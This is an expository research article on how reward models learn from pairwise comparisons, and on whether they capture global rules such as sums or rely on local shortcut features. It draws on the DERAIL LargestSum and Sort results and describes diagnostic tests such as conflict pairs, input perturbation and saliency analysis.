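# Whether learned reward models capture sums and other global comparisons or rely on local features

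## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what makes a judgement global

A reward model is a learned function that gives a piece of behaviour or text a single number, higher for better. Developers use one when they can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it, as with a clear summary or a robot's backflip. They collect judgements of which of two items is better, then train a neural network to give the preferred item the higher number. What the network has learned matters because another system is then trained to do whatever raises that number.

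Some comparisons depend on one visible part of each item, while others depend on all the parts at once, such as which of two lists has the larger total or which of two proofs has no false step. A network can get many comparisons of the second kind right even though its score depends on only some of the input. Explaining how this happens requires a fairly exact account of how a reward is learned from comparisons.

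### From pairs to a number

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in this way, using a method that later papers call DRLHP. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A reward network learned to predict these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent by trial and error, changed the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more predicted reward. The new behaviour supplied new clips, and the process repeated. The network scored each step separately, and a clip's predicted reward was the sum of its step scores.

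For language models, the items are usually two responses to the same prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and outputs a single number. The two numbers are combined only in the training loss, so any adding up over a response has to happen while the model scores that response. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, though a reward can also be computed directly from the probabilities that a language model gives to a response.

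A trained reward model has several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. As *VerifyBench* (2025) describes it, the reward model scores N candidate answers and the system returns the top one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the language model on the responses that scored highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that developers also use reward models to filter training data.

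### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual recipe for fitting the numbers goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare its use here to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item labeled better. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

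Suppose the model gives response A a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that A is better is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If A is labelled better, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If B is labelled better, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference. The magnitude of this slope equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.31 when the label agrees with the model and 0.69 when it does not. With a difference of 5 in the right direction, the slope falls to 0.007. A pair that the model already orders correctly with confidence therefore hardly changes it, whatever the reason for its confidence.

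Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the difference at 0.8 and changes nothing that depends on it, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under the RLHF objective. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then divides by the total over all responses to that prompt. A constant added to every response's reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. Practitioners therefore set zero by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

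Comparisons reveal the size of reward differences only if the labeler sometimes makes mistakes. If labelers err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, they pick A over B 69% of the time when A's reward is 0.8 higher, and more often when the gap is larger, so the gap can be estimated from the frequencies. A labeler who never errs always picks the better item, however small the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noiseless comparisons of behaviour carry information only about order. On such data the loss has no minimum, because once the model orders every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten lowers the loss again.

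Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses need only match the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change to the values that preserves their order. For example, a model that outputs the cube of a list's total ranks lists as well as one that outputs the total. For this purpose, "capturing a sum" can therefore only mean ordering items as their sums would. Order alone is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent then maximises the average reward. A certain total of 1.1 beats an even chance of 0 or 1.5, which averages 0.75, but after cubing, the gamble has the higher average, at about 1.69 against 1.33.

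All this assumes that some set of scores explains the labels. There may be no such set, because people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then targets the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The same weighting applies when the labels are perfect but the network falls short of the true rule, so the network can be badly wrong on a rare type of pair with little effect on the average.

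### Local features and global comparisons

The list (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) ranks above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by largest entry (0.9 against 0.5) but below it by total (1.1 against 1.5).

A local feature can be read from a small part of the input, such as the first number in a list, one phrase in an essay, or one moment in a clip. The right answer to a global comparison depends on all the parts together. Suppose the labels favor the list with the larger total. A model whose reward is the total gives the second list a probability of σ(0.4), about 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. A model whose reward is just the first number gives it 0.40, for a loss of 0.91, and orders the pair wrongly. Many other pairs don't distinguish the two models. For example, both rank (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) above (0.5, 0.2, 0.4).

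Global rules differ in how much accuracy is lost by reading only some of the entries. In a sum, each entry contributes a little, so ignoring a few loses only some accuracy. The same is true of a majority rule, which adds up yes-or-no votes and checks whether the total is more than half. When the reward is the largest or smallest entry, a single entry determines it, but finding that entry requires looking at all of them. Someone who reads five of ten entries in random order will see the largest only half the time.

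Other rules require every part to be correct, so a strong part cannot make up for a weak one as it can in a total. A proof, for example, is invalid if one step is false. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models of language, includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where a single u in the last line makes an otherwise perfect response fail. A model that reads only the opening of a response will catch only the violations that occur there.

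Parity, meaning whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is the extreme case of a global judgement because changing any one digit flips the answer. If the digits are fair coin tosses, a reader who has seen all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of being right. A high score on new strings of this sort is therefore good evidence that a model has used every digit. A high score on totals is much weaker evidence, because reading only part of the input already improves a guess about the total.

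A total is made up of local features. The reward of a three-number list can be written as a weighted sum with weights w1, w2 and w3, which are all equal for the true total. In the example, the first list leads by 0.4 in the first position and trails by 0.4 in each of the others, so the model ranks the lists wrongly exactly when w1 exceeds w2 + w3. Weights of (1, 0, 0) fail because they leave out two numbers. Weights of (3, 1, 1) also fail, giving scores of 2.9 and 2.5, although the model uses all three numbers. With (2, 1, 1), the lists tie. A model that fails to capture a total therefore either omits parts or weights them wrongly, and both failures come in degrees. Parity has no such partial versions, because no weighted sum of the digits orders strings by parity.

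### Shortcuts, accuracy and labels with a known answer

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label right. If the lists contain random numbers, the first entry is a shortcut, because it is part of the total and so the list with the larger first entry will have the larger total more often than not.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, shows how an algorithm can score well for the wrong reason. In its EarlyTerm tasks, an agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of an imitation-learning algorithm had a built-in bias towards prolonging episodes, so they matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random choice in the −1 version. The bias came from the implementations rather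 than from a pattern in the data, so it is not strictly a shortcut, but like a shortcut it would have misled a tester who ran only the +1 version.

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the better item gets the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%. Malik and colleagues use one right response and three wrong ones for most of their benchmark, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The top reward model in their 2025 results identified the right response in 98.4% of cases where the wrong ones were off topic, but in only 66.3% where they broke a precise instruction. That gap is consistent with a model that overlooks parts of a response, but also with other explanations, such as trouble with spelling. Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model could rank well on the benchmark and still train a language model poorly if the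 two came from different model families.

Human labels make accuracy harder to interpret. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group about 77%. Christiano and colleagues accounted for some of this disagreement in their loss by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. A reward model that matches 75% of such labels may have learned nearly everything it can from them, or may have missed something systematic. We also can't know what rule a labeler followed on a given pair.

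Researchers therefore use synthetic comparisons alongside human ones. A synthetic comparison is calculated from a known reward, so the right answer is known. Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, a sentiment classifier labelled film-review continuations, so the experimenters could later measure how much of the same reward the trained model earned. *DERAIL* includes LargestSum, a task of identifying which half of a vector of numbers has the larger sum. Freire and colleagues liken such tasks to unit tests in software engineering because they are quick and can show which component failed, though they are less realistic than a full trial.

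Comparisons labelled by a known rule are somewhat artificial. Without noise, the labels indicate which item is better but not by how much, as Skalse and colleagues showed, and a rule that fits in one line of code is a crude substitute for a reader's opinion of an essay. Human comparisons are still needed to test whether a reward model suits its actual job. But researchers can check a model's reward against the rule itself, part by part, only when they know the rule. A model that does well when the rule is a total may have learned that total, a version that gives some parts too much weight, or a cue that usually agrees with it. It is not yet clear which of these training on comparisons tends to produce, or how much the answer depends on the network, the data and the way the model turns parts into a score.

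## The LargestSum test and its results

In each round of LargestSum, the environment draws 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent guesses whether the first 25 or the last 25 have the larger sum. The round ends after this guess, which earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Freire and colleagues presented the task as one of the tests in DERAIL at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020.

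LargestSum gives only indirect evidence on whether a learned reward can capture a total. The task suits the question because the right answer depends on all 50 numbers and a one-line program can check it. But Freire and colleagues scored the agent's answers rather than the reward model that trained it, and several things besides faulty addition can lower that score.

### The task and the experiment

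Let D be the sum of the first half minus the sum of the second half. The first half is the right answer when D is positive. Each half adds up to 12.5 on average, and D has a standard deviation of about 2. Changing one number can move D by at most 1, so on roughly 60% of lists, changing a single number could not reverse the answer.

The paper's main text and appendix label the two actions in opposite ways. In the main text, action 1 means the first half, but in the appendix's formula it earns the reward when the second half is at least as large. Swapping the labels doesn't change the task's difficulty, but anyone who reruns it should check which version the code follows.

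In each LargestSum play, the reward model receives a list and an answer and has to score whether the answer is right. A comparison pairs two plays, usually with different lists, and the better play is the one with the right answer, regardless of which list has the larger total. DRLHP normally adds up the network's scores over the steps of a clip, but a LargestSum play has only one step, so the network has to do all the adding itself.

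Freire and colleagues tested several types of algorithm on the task. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert's choices by supervised learning, without learning a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) train one network to distinguish the expert's choices from the agent's, then reward the agent for choices that resemble the expert's. DRLHP learned from comparisons that a program computed from the true reward. As a baseline, they also trained agents directly on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

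Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with each of 15 random seeds. The team kept most settings at their defaults and did no tuning. The imitation methods also received 500,000 steps of expert play, which in a one-step task means 500,000 lists with the right answer attached. DRLHP's comparisons came from the policy's own plays during training.

The team scored each trained policy by averaging its reward over 1,000 rounds and rescaling the result so that random choice scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Random choice is right half the time on LargestSum, so a policy that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1. A score of 0.5 means 75% accuracy, and 0.8 means 90%. With 1,000 rounds, the standard error of a policy's accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, so large gaps between seeds reflect real differences between the policies.

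### Copying answers worked better than learning a reward

Behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum, while most of the other methods fell short. A policy must use nearly all 50 numbers in a list to be right on nearly every list, so supervised training can evidently teach a network something close to the full sum, at least with half a million correct answers to learn from. The other methods' shortfall therefore comes from some part of learning a reward and training a policy on it.

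Some of the shortfall on LargestSum came from the code. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, and the one from the Stable Baselines library scored significantly lower than the other two on this task. DRLHP's results also varied widely between seeds across the suite, with some runs reaching the expert's level and others doing little better than random choice. PPO trained on the true reward came close to the expert in most runs across the suite. That makes policy training a less likely cause of the shortfall, although a fixed and correct reward is easier to learn from than one that keeps changing.

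Freire and colleagues ran DRLHP and one implementation of AIRL in two versions. In one, the reward model received the list (the state) and the answer (the action). In the other, it received only the list. The state-only versions did poorly on LargestSum, which they attribute to the task's reward depending on the action.

The state-only versions could hardly have done better, because a state-only model gives a list the same score whichever half the agent names. The agent therefore has no basis for choosing between the halves, even if the model has learned to add perfectly. If the agent is right more often when the gap between the halves is wide, a state-only model could predict many comparisons by computing the size of the gap. Its pairwise accuracy would then be above 50%, but it still wouldn't help the agent choose. The low scores of these versions are not evidence about whether reward models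 can learn sums.

### A linear problem for the policy but not for the reward

Freire and colleagues describe LargestSum as a "simple linear classification problem", which is accurate for a policy. The agent can give each number in the first half a weight of +1 and each in the second half a weight of −1, add the weighted numbers to get D, and name the first half if D is positive.

A reward model has a harder job, because it must score the answer as well as the list. Consider a reward that is linear in both:

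r(s, a) = w·s + va + b

Here s is the list, w·s is a weighted sum of its numbers, a is the action (1 for the first half, as in the main text, and 0 for the second), and v and b are constants. Subtracting the reward of one answer from that of the other gives

r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) = v

for every list. The weighted sum cancels. A linear reward therefore favours the same half on every list, or neither, and an agent that follows it is right half the time, however good the weights w are.

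A reward that multiplies the list's total by the answer avoids this problem. The simplest such reward is r(s, a) = (2a − 1)D, which equals D when the agent names the first half and −D when it names the second. The table shows both kinds of reward for two lists of four numbers, with D + 0.1a as the linear reward.

| List (first half; second half) | D | Answer | True reward | Linear reward | Product reward |
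|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4; 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2 | First half | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.4; 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2 | Second half | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.3; 0.8, 0.4 | −0.7 | First half | 0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.3; 0.8, 0.4 | −0.7 | Second half | 1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The linear reward scores the first half higher on both lists. The product reward is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one, so it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Unlike the true reward, it also scores a right answer higher when the gap is wider, but this is harmless when the agent makes one choice per list and only the order of the two scores matters.

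The difficulty is again parity, here with only two yes-or-no facts. An answer is right when the two facts agree, namely whether the first half is larger and whether the agent named it, and no weighted sum of them can detect agreement. GAIL and AIRL face the same difficulty because the expert and the agent receive the same kinds of list, and the expert names each half about equally often. A network can therefore distinguish the expert from the agent only by using lists and answers in combination.

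A neural network can represent the combination easily. With one hidden layer, two units are enough:

- h₁ = max(0, D − 25(1 − a))
- h₀ = max(0, −D − 25a)

D always lies between −25 and 25, so subtracting 25 is enough to switch a unit off. When the agent names the first half, only h₁ can be positive, and it equals D if D is positive. When the agent names the second half, only h₀ can be positive, and it equals −D if D is negative. So h₁ + h₀ equals |D| for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each unit contains the whole 50-number sum.

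Training still has to find such a solution. While the agent is guessing, neither a single number nor the answer alone predicts whether the answer is right. The simplest useful cue is a high number in the first half together with the answer "first half", or the equivalent for the second half. A shortcut therefore has to include the answer, and a reward model that relied on one would correctly multiply the numbers by the answer but lack weights for some of the numbers.

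An experimenter could separate these two steps by doing the multiplication in advance. If the network received each number already multiplied by (2a − 1), the correct reward would be linear in its inputs, and so would the difference between the rewards of two plays. Learning from comparisons would then be another linear classification problem. Freire and colleagues report no such run, so their scores reflect the difficulty of both finding the product and weighting 50 numbers correctly.

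### How useful comparisons run out

DRLHP runs in a loop, with each newly trained policy generating the next plays to compare. In *Preference Comparisons*, part of the documentation for a related code library called imitation, the default settings choose clips at random and compute the labels from the true reward.

In LargestSum every play earns either 1 or 0. A pair has a better item only if one answer is right and the other wrong. If the policy is right with probability p and the two plays are independent, the chance of this is

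p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

As training makes the policy more accurate, fewer pairs contain one item that is better than the other, so comparisons yield fewer of the labels that training relies on. Half of all pairs have a better item when the policy is guessing, but the share falls to 18% at 90% accuracy and about 2% at 99%. Collecting 1,000 such pairs therefore takes about 2,000 comparisons at the start, 5,600 at 90% accuracy and 50,000 at 99%.

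All the other pairs are ties. Freire and colleagues do not state how their implementation labels a tie, but none of the obvious choices would help the reward model much. If the program discards ties, the model learns nothing from them. If it labels each tie as a 50/50 preference, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two rewards toward the same value, and a model that gives every play the same score fits those labels perfectly. Picking a winner at random has the same effect on average but adds noise.

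Results from EarlyTerm, another DERAIL task, suggest that ties had little effect in practice. Every step in EarlyTerm has the same reward, so all clips of equal length tie. DRLHP's results there ranged from expert level to random. Freire and colleagues explain that the agent kept its randomly initialised reward throughout training. Some of those random rewards happened to produce the right behaviour.

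Late pairs with a better item are rare, but each contains one of the policy's mistakes. A policy that uses only some of the numbers makes mistakes on exactly the lists where those numbers favor the wrong answer. These few pairs therefore include the cases that could reveal a partial sum, which partly makes up for their scarcity.

Freire and colleagues describe a more persistent problem with the loop. If the agent finds a good situation that the reward model has never scored, the predicted reward is essentially random, and so probably lower than for a fairly good situation it has already scored. Training then steers the agent away from the new situation, so the reward model never gets the comparisons that would correct it.

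The agent in LargestSum can't choose its lists, but it can stop giving one of the two answers. A policy might settle early on always naming the first half. It would be right half the time, so half of its pairs would still have a better item, and there would be plenty of labels. The reward r(s, a) = D orders all of those pairs correctly, because the first half is the right answer whenever D is positive. The reward model could therefore learn this function of all 50 numbers and reach 100% accuracy on the policy's own plays. But the function doesn't depend on the agent's answer, so it would give the agent no reason to name the second half. This is one way a run could stay at the level of random choice, though there is no direct evidence that it happened in the DERAIL runs.

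### Three attempted repairs

Because they suspected that the comparisons lacked variety, Freire and colleagues tried three changes to DRLHP:

- They slowed the policy's learning, so that its choices stayed fairly random for longer.
- They replaced 10% of the agent's choices with random ones when collecting plays for comparison.
- They gave the agent a bonus for plays unlike those already compared. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and used the size of its errors. The predictor trained only on plays submitted for comparison, so a common kind of play could still earn the bonus if the labeler had rarely received it.

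The random actions and the bonus each improved results significantly on LargestSum. Slower learning was not credited with a significant improvement there, though it gave a modest gain on Branching, where the agent must make ten correct choices in a row to receive any reward. The random actions were the safest change overall, scoring similarly to or higher than the original on every task. The bonus did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, where Freire and colleagues suspect it made the agent explore too much.

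They conjecture that LargestSum "likely benefits from more balanced labels". This may mean a better mix of right and wrong answers. A random choice is right half the time, so replacing 10% of a policy's choices with random ones changes its accuracy from p to 0.9p + 0.05.

| Policy's accuracy | Pairs with a better item, original | Pairs with a better item, 10% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
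| 70% | 42% | 44% |
| 90% | 18% | 24% |
| 99% | 2% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 9.5% |

The calculation supports the conjecture only for a policy that is already good. When the policy is 99% accurate, random actions produce more than five times as many useful pairs, but at 70% they produce hardly any more, and the policy already produces plenty. A shortage of useful pairs can therefore explain why progress slows at high accuracy, but not why a run stalls halfway.

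Random actions also produce answers that the policy would otherwise avoid, an effect the table leaves out. With random actions, an agent that always named the first half would name the second in 5% of the plays sent for comparison. The reward r(s, a) = D would then get some pairs wrong, and those errors would push the reward model toward the product. The bonus probably works similarly. Every list of 50 random numbers is new, so a neglected answer is one of the few things that can make a play stand out.

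A better balance between the two answers is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as a better balance between right and wrong answers. The result for slower learning doesn't settle which is correct, because slower learning should have kept the plays varied for longer but also left the policy less time to improve within 500,000 steps. A record of how often the policy named each half during training would be more informative.

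Whichever explanation is correct, the improvement came from changing which plays were sent for comparison, while the kind of reward model stayed the same. At least part of DRLHP's shortfall on LargestSum therefore came from the data, not from a limit on what its reward network could represent.

### The contrast with Sort

The methods ranked very differently on Sort, another DERAIL task that depends on relations among numbers, than on LargestSum. In Sort, the agent receives four random numbers and has eight moves, each swapping two of them. The reward for a move is the change in how many numbers are in their correct sorted position, plus 1 if the move leaves the list fully sorted.

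In the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4), no number is in the right position. Swapping the first two gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4) and earns a reward of 1, because 0.2 is now in place. Swapping 0.7 with 0.4 earns another 1. Swapping the last two then puts both remaining numbers in place and completes the list, for a reward of 3. A number's right position depends on how many of the others are smaller, so judging whether it is in place also requires comparing it with the whole list.

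Behavioural cloning, the best method on LargestSum, earned no reward on Sort. The state-only version of DRLHP, which did poorly on LargestSum, scored highest there among methods that learn from demonstrations or comparisons, and its results varied little between seeds. Even PPO with the true reward fell short of the expert's level in some runs.

For Sort, a reward model can steer an agent towards a sorted list by counting the numbers in the correct position, without information about which swap the agent made. Freire and colleagues suggest that the state-only version had an advantage because the true reward also depends only on the state and there are fewer parameters to learn. That explanation doesn't fit AIRL, whose state-only version did worse on Sort than the version that also received the action.

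Sort is some evidence that preference comparisons can teach a reward that depends on relations between numbers, since Freire and colleagues argue that an agent must compare elements to do well on new lists. But Sort uses only four numbers, while LargestSum uses 50. Sort also rewards partial progress, so a reward model that judged only some positions correctly would still help the agent. The two tasks also differ in the number of moves and the role of the action. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the length of the list made LargestSum hard for DRLHP.

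### What the scores measured

Freire and colleagues built LargestSum to measure how well algorithms handle high-dimensional input. Their design rules required each task to test a single capability, so that the cause of a failure would be clear. LargestSum does not fully meet this standard. A low score may come from the number of entries, from the need to combine the list with the answer, from a lack of variety in the comparisons, or from the training of the policy.

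The obvious way to test the effect of dimension would be to vary the length of the list. The team did a similar experiment on another task, NoisyObs, in which an agent must reach the centre of a grid while its observations contain irrelevant random numbers. They ran DRLHP with between 5 and 500 of these numbers, using 24 seeds and 3 million steps. The average return was higher with 50 than with either 5 or 500. They attribute this to a moderate amount of noise making the agent's behaviour more varied, which helped exploration, even though noise makes the true reward harder to recover. The experiment therefore didn't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of exploration. For LargestSum, an experimenter could avoid this problem by training the reward model on a fixed set of plays with random answers. In half of the pairs from such a set, one play would always be better than the other.

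The experiment did not examine which of the 50 numbers a reward model used, and the policy's score is not enough to determine this. A policy could score somewhat below the expert because its reward model left out ten of the numbers, because the model weighted them unevenly, or because the model computed the right total but the policy had not finished learning.

A good score can also mislead. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), including Gleave from the DERAIL team, point out that work on reward learning has mostly judged a reward by the policy trained alongside it. They show that a reward that passes this test may fail to train a new policy from scratch. This could happen on LargestSum. Late in training, the comparisons contain few wrong answers, so the reward model gets little training in scoring them, but a new policy would start out wrong half the time.

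The 2020 results appear to be the only published ones for LargestSum. The task is still available in seals, a free package of test environments from the DERAIL team, and seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists it alongside Sort. Later runs in imitation's *Benchmark Summary* use the package's simulated robots, such as Ant and HalfCheetah. HumanCompatibleAI's *seals User Guide* explains that the developers adapted these robot tasks by removing cues that could reveal the reward, including the points at which episodes end. Their Atari games now have episodes of constant length, but most still show the score on the screen, where a reward model could read it. The project's code repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *seals* (2020), received mainly maintenance changes in August and September 2023. In June 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *seals*, an entry in an index of open-source software, still listed the package as last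 updated in September 2023 and in "early beta".

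## What accuracy hides, and tests that show which parts are used

Accuracy alone can't show whether a LargestSum reward model leaves out numbers, weights them unevenly or adds them all with random errors. Telling these apart requires tests that change the input and measure how the reward changes.

### How far part of a sum goes

Subtract 0.5 from every number in the list, so that each is equally likely to be positive or negative. This leaves D, the first half's sum minus the second half's, unchanged, because both halves lose 12.5. Now suppose a reward model counts only k of the 50 numbers, with the right signs, and call its partial difference C. The numbers are independent and each has a variance of 1/12, so C has a variance of k/12 and D has 50/12. Their covariance is k/12, because they share only the k counted numbers. The correlation between them is therefore

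ρ = (k/12) / √(k/12 × 50/12) = √(k/50).

An agent that follows this model names the right half whenever C and D have the same sign. Sums of many independent numbers are close to normally distributed, which allows the use of an old result called Sheppard's formula. As O'Donnell (2014) states it in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. So

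accuracy = 1 − arccos(√(k/50))/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√(k/50))/π.

The comparisons that train a reward model on LargestSum are easier than this because they usually pair a right answer to one list with a wrong answer to another, so a strong signal from one list can make up for a mistake on the other. If the model's reward is C for the answer "first half" and −C for "second half", the same kind of calculation gives a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(√(k/100)). The figures below come from these two formulas, not from experiments.

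| Numbers counted (k) | Right half named | Right answer scored above a wrong answer to another list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 25 | 75% | 83% |
| 40 | 85% | 94% |
| 45 | 90% | 97% |
| 49 | 95.5% | 99.4% |

So a reward model could order 94% of held-out comparisons correctly while ignoring a fifth of every list. The normal approximation slightly overestimates accuracy when the model leaves out a single number, giving 95.5% where a direct calculation gives 95.1%.

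At k = 25, the model's accuracy is exactly 75%, because the counted and uncounted numbers contribute equally variable amounts to D. Half the time the two contributions have the same sign, and the model is right. When they have opposite signs, the model is right only if the counted contribution is larger in magnitude, which happens half the time. The model is therefore wrong on exactly the lists where its cue disagrees with the total.

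Majority votes follow a similar formula. O'Donnell considers an election in which faulty machines misrecord each vote with some fixed probability. If that probability is 10% and there are many voters, each voting at random, the wrong side wins about 20% of the time.

A model that weights the numbers unequally can have the same accuracy as one that ignores some of them. If every weight has the right sign, the correlation with the true difference is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by √(50 × the sum of their squares). If five numbers have a weight of 6 and the other 45 have a weight of 1, the correlation is 75/√(50 × 225), or 0.71, the same as for k = 25. A model with these weights uses all 50 numbers but is right only about 75% of the time.

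### Conflict pairs

A conflict pair is a test pair built so that the global rule and a suspected cue give opposite answers. For LargestSum, the pair is the two possible answers for one list. Suppose the model counts only the first 13 numbers of the first half and the first 12 of the second. If the counted numbers sum to 0.8 more in the first half and the uncounted ones sum to 1.1 more in the second, the second half has the larger total, but the model scores "first half" higher. To collect such lists, a tester can draw lists at random and keep the quarter in which the counted numbers give a different answer from the full list. The 25-number model scores 0% on this set, and a model that computes the true total scores 100%.

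The test depends on the tester guessing which cue the model uses. If the tester suspects the other 25 numbers and builds conflict pairs against those, the 25-number model scores 100%, because whenever the uncounted numbers favor the wrong answer, the counted ones must favor the right one. The halves of the conflict pairs in this set also differ by only about 0.95 on average, compared with 1.85 for pairs where the cue and the total agree, so a model that adds every number imprecisely would do worse on conflict pairs too. A fair comparison uses agreeing pairs with equally small differences.

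*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes an early test of this sort for language. Its largest reward models tended to score long summaries higher, so an edit that improves a summary while shortening it sets quality against length. A 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher in only 62.6% of such cases. That is above chance, so the model didn't use length alone.

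Accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing is an even clearer sign that a model relies on a cue. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), one reward model was trained to learn which of two jump pads a game character should head for. For the right-hand pad, its test accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of training comparisons grew. The paper suggests that the model had learned to prefer short paths from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. A second reward model, built on the trained agent's image encoder, reached 100%.

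A tester who doesn't suspect a particular cue can train a policy on the reward and see how the policy behaves. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each and averaging the policy results over three seeds.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
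|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

A policy might fail only because reinforcement learning went badly, so Tien and colleagues checked how the learned rewards scored the failing policy and the good one. On every task, the failing policy scored higher. Each pair of behaviours is a conflict pair missing from the held-out comparisons, and training the policy exposed it without anyone having to name the cue. In the feeding task, most training runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth rather than the distance, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

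This method would do little for LargestSum, where the agent can't choose its lists. A policy trained on the 25-number reward would encounter conflict lists only as often as they occur by chance, and would stay at 75%.

### Changing one part at a time

A tester can find which numbers a LargestSum model uses by holding the answer fixed, adding 0.1 to each of the 50 numbers in turn, and recording how the reward changes. If the reward is the true difference, it rises when the number is in the half the agent named and falls by the same amount when the number is in the other half. In the 25-number model, half of the changes have no effect. The test takes 51 evaluations per list and doesn't require guessing the cue. The tester should record the reward itself, not just which answer scores higher, because changing a single number rarely changes which one does.

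If changing a number in one list doesn't change the reward, the model may still use that number. The two-unit network described earlier for LargestSum gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, so small changes to a clearly wrong play don't change the reward, even though each unit contains the full sum. The test therefore has to cover many lists and both answers. The test can also miss a wrong rule that uses the right input. For example, as long as the spoon is in front of the face, moving it nearer raises the reward whether the model uses distance or signed difference.

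Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied this idea to image-based rewards. They used gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, and occlusion maps, which show how the reward changes when a region is blurred. Their networks learned by regression on the true reward from an expert's play, which is easier than learning from comparisons, so noisy or scarce preferences can't explain the errors they found.

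In one of their tasks, an agent on a small grid moves to a goal block in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and earns 1 when it covers the block. The network received the images before and after each move. A correct rule would find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second, but the gradients were large only for the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was giving 0 if any goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. They then made images to test the guess:

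- With no goal in the scene at all, the network's output was close to 1, though the right answer was 0.
- With two goals and the agent covering one of them, it was close to 0, though the right answer was 1.
- With many goals, it was a large negative number.

During training, the goal appeared only in two corners, so checking two small patches would have been enough to predict the reward.

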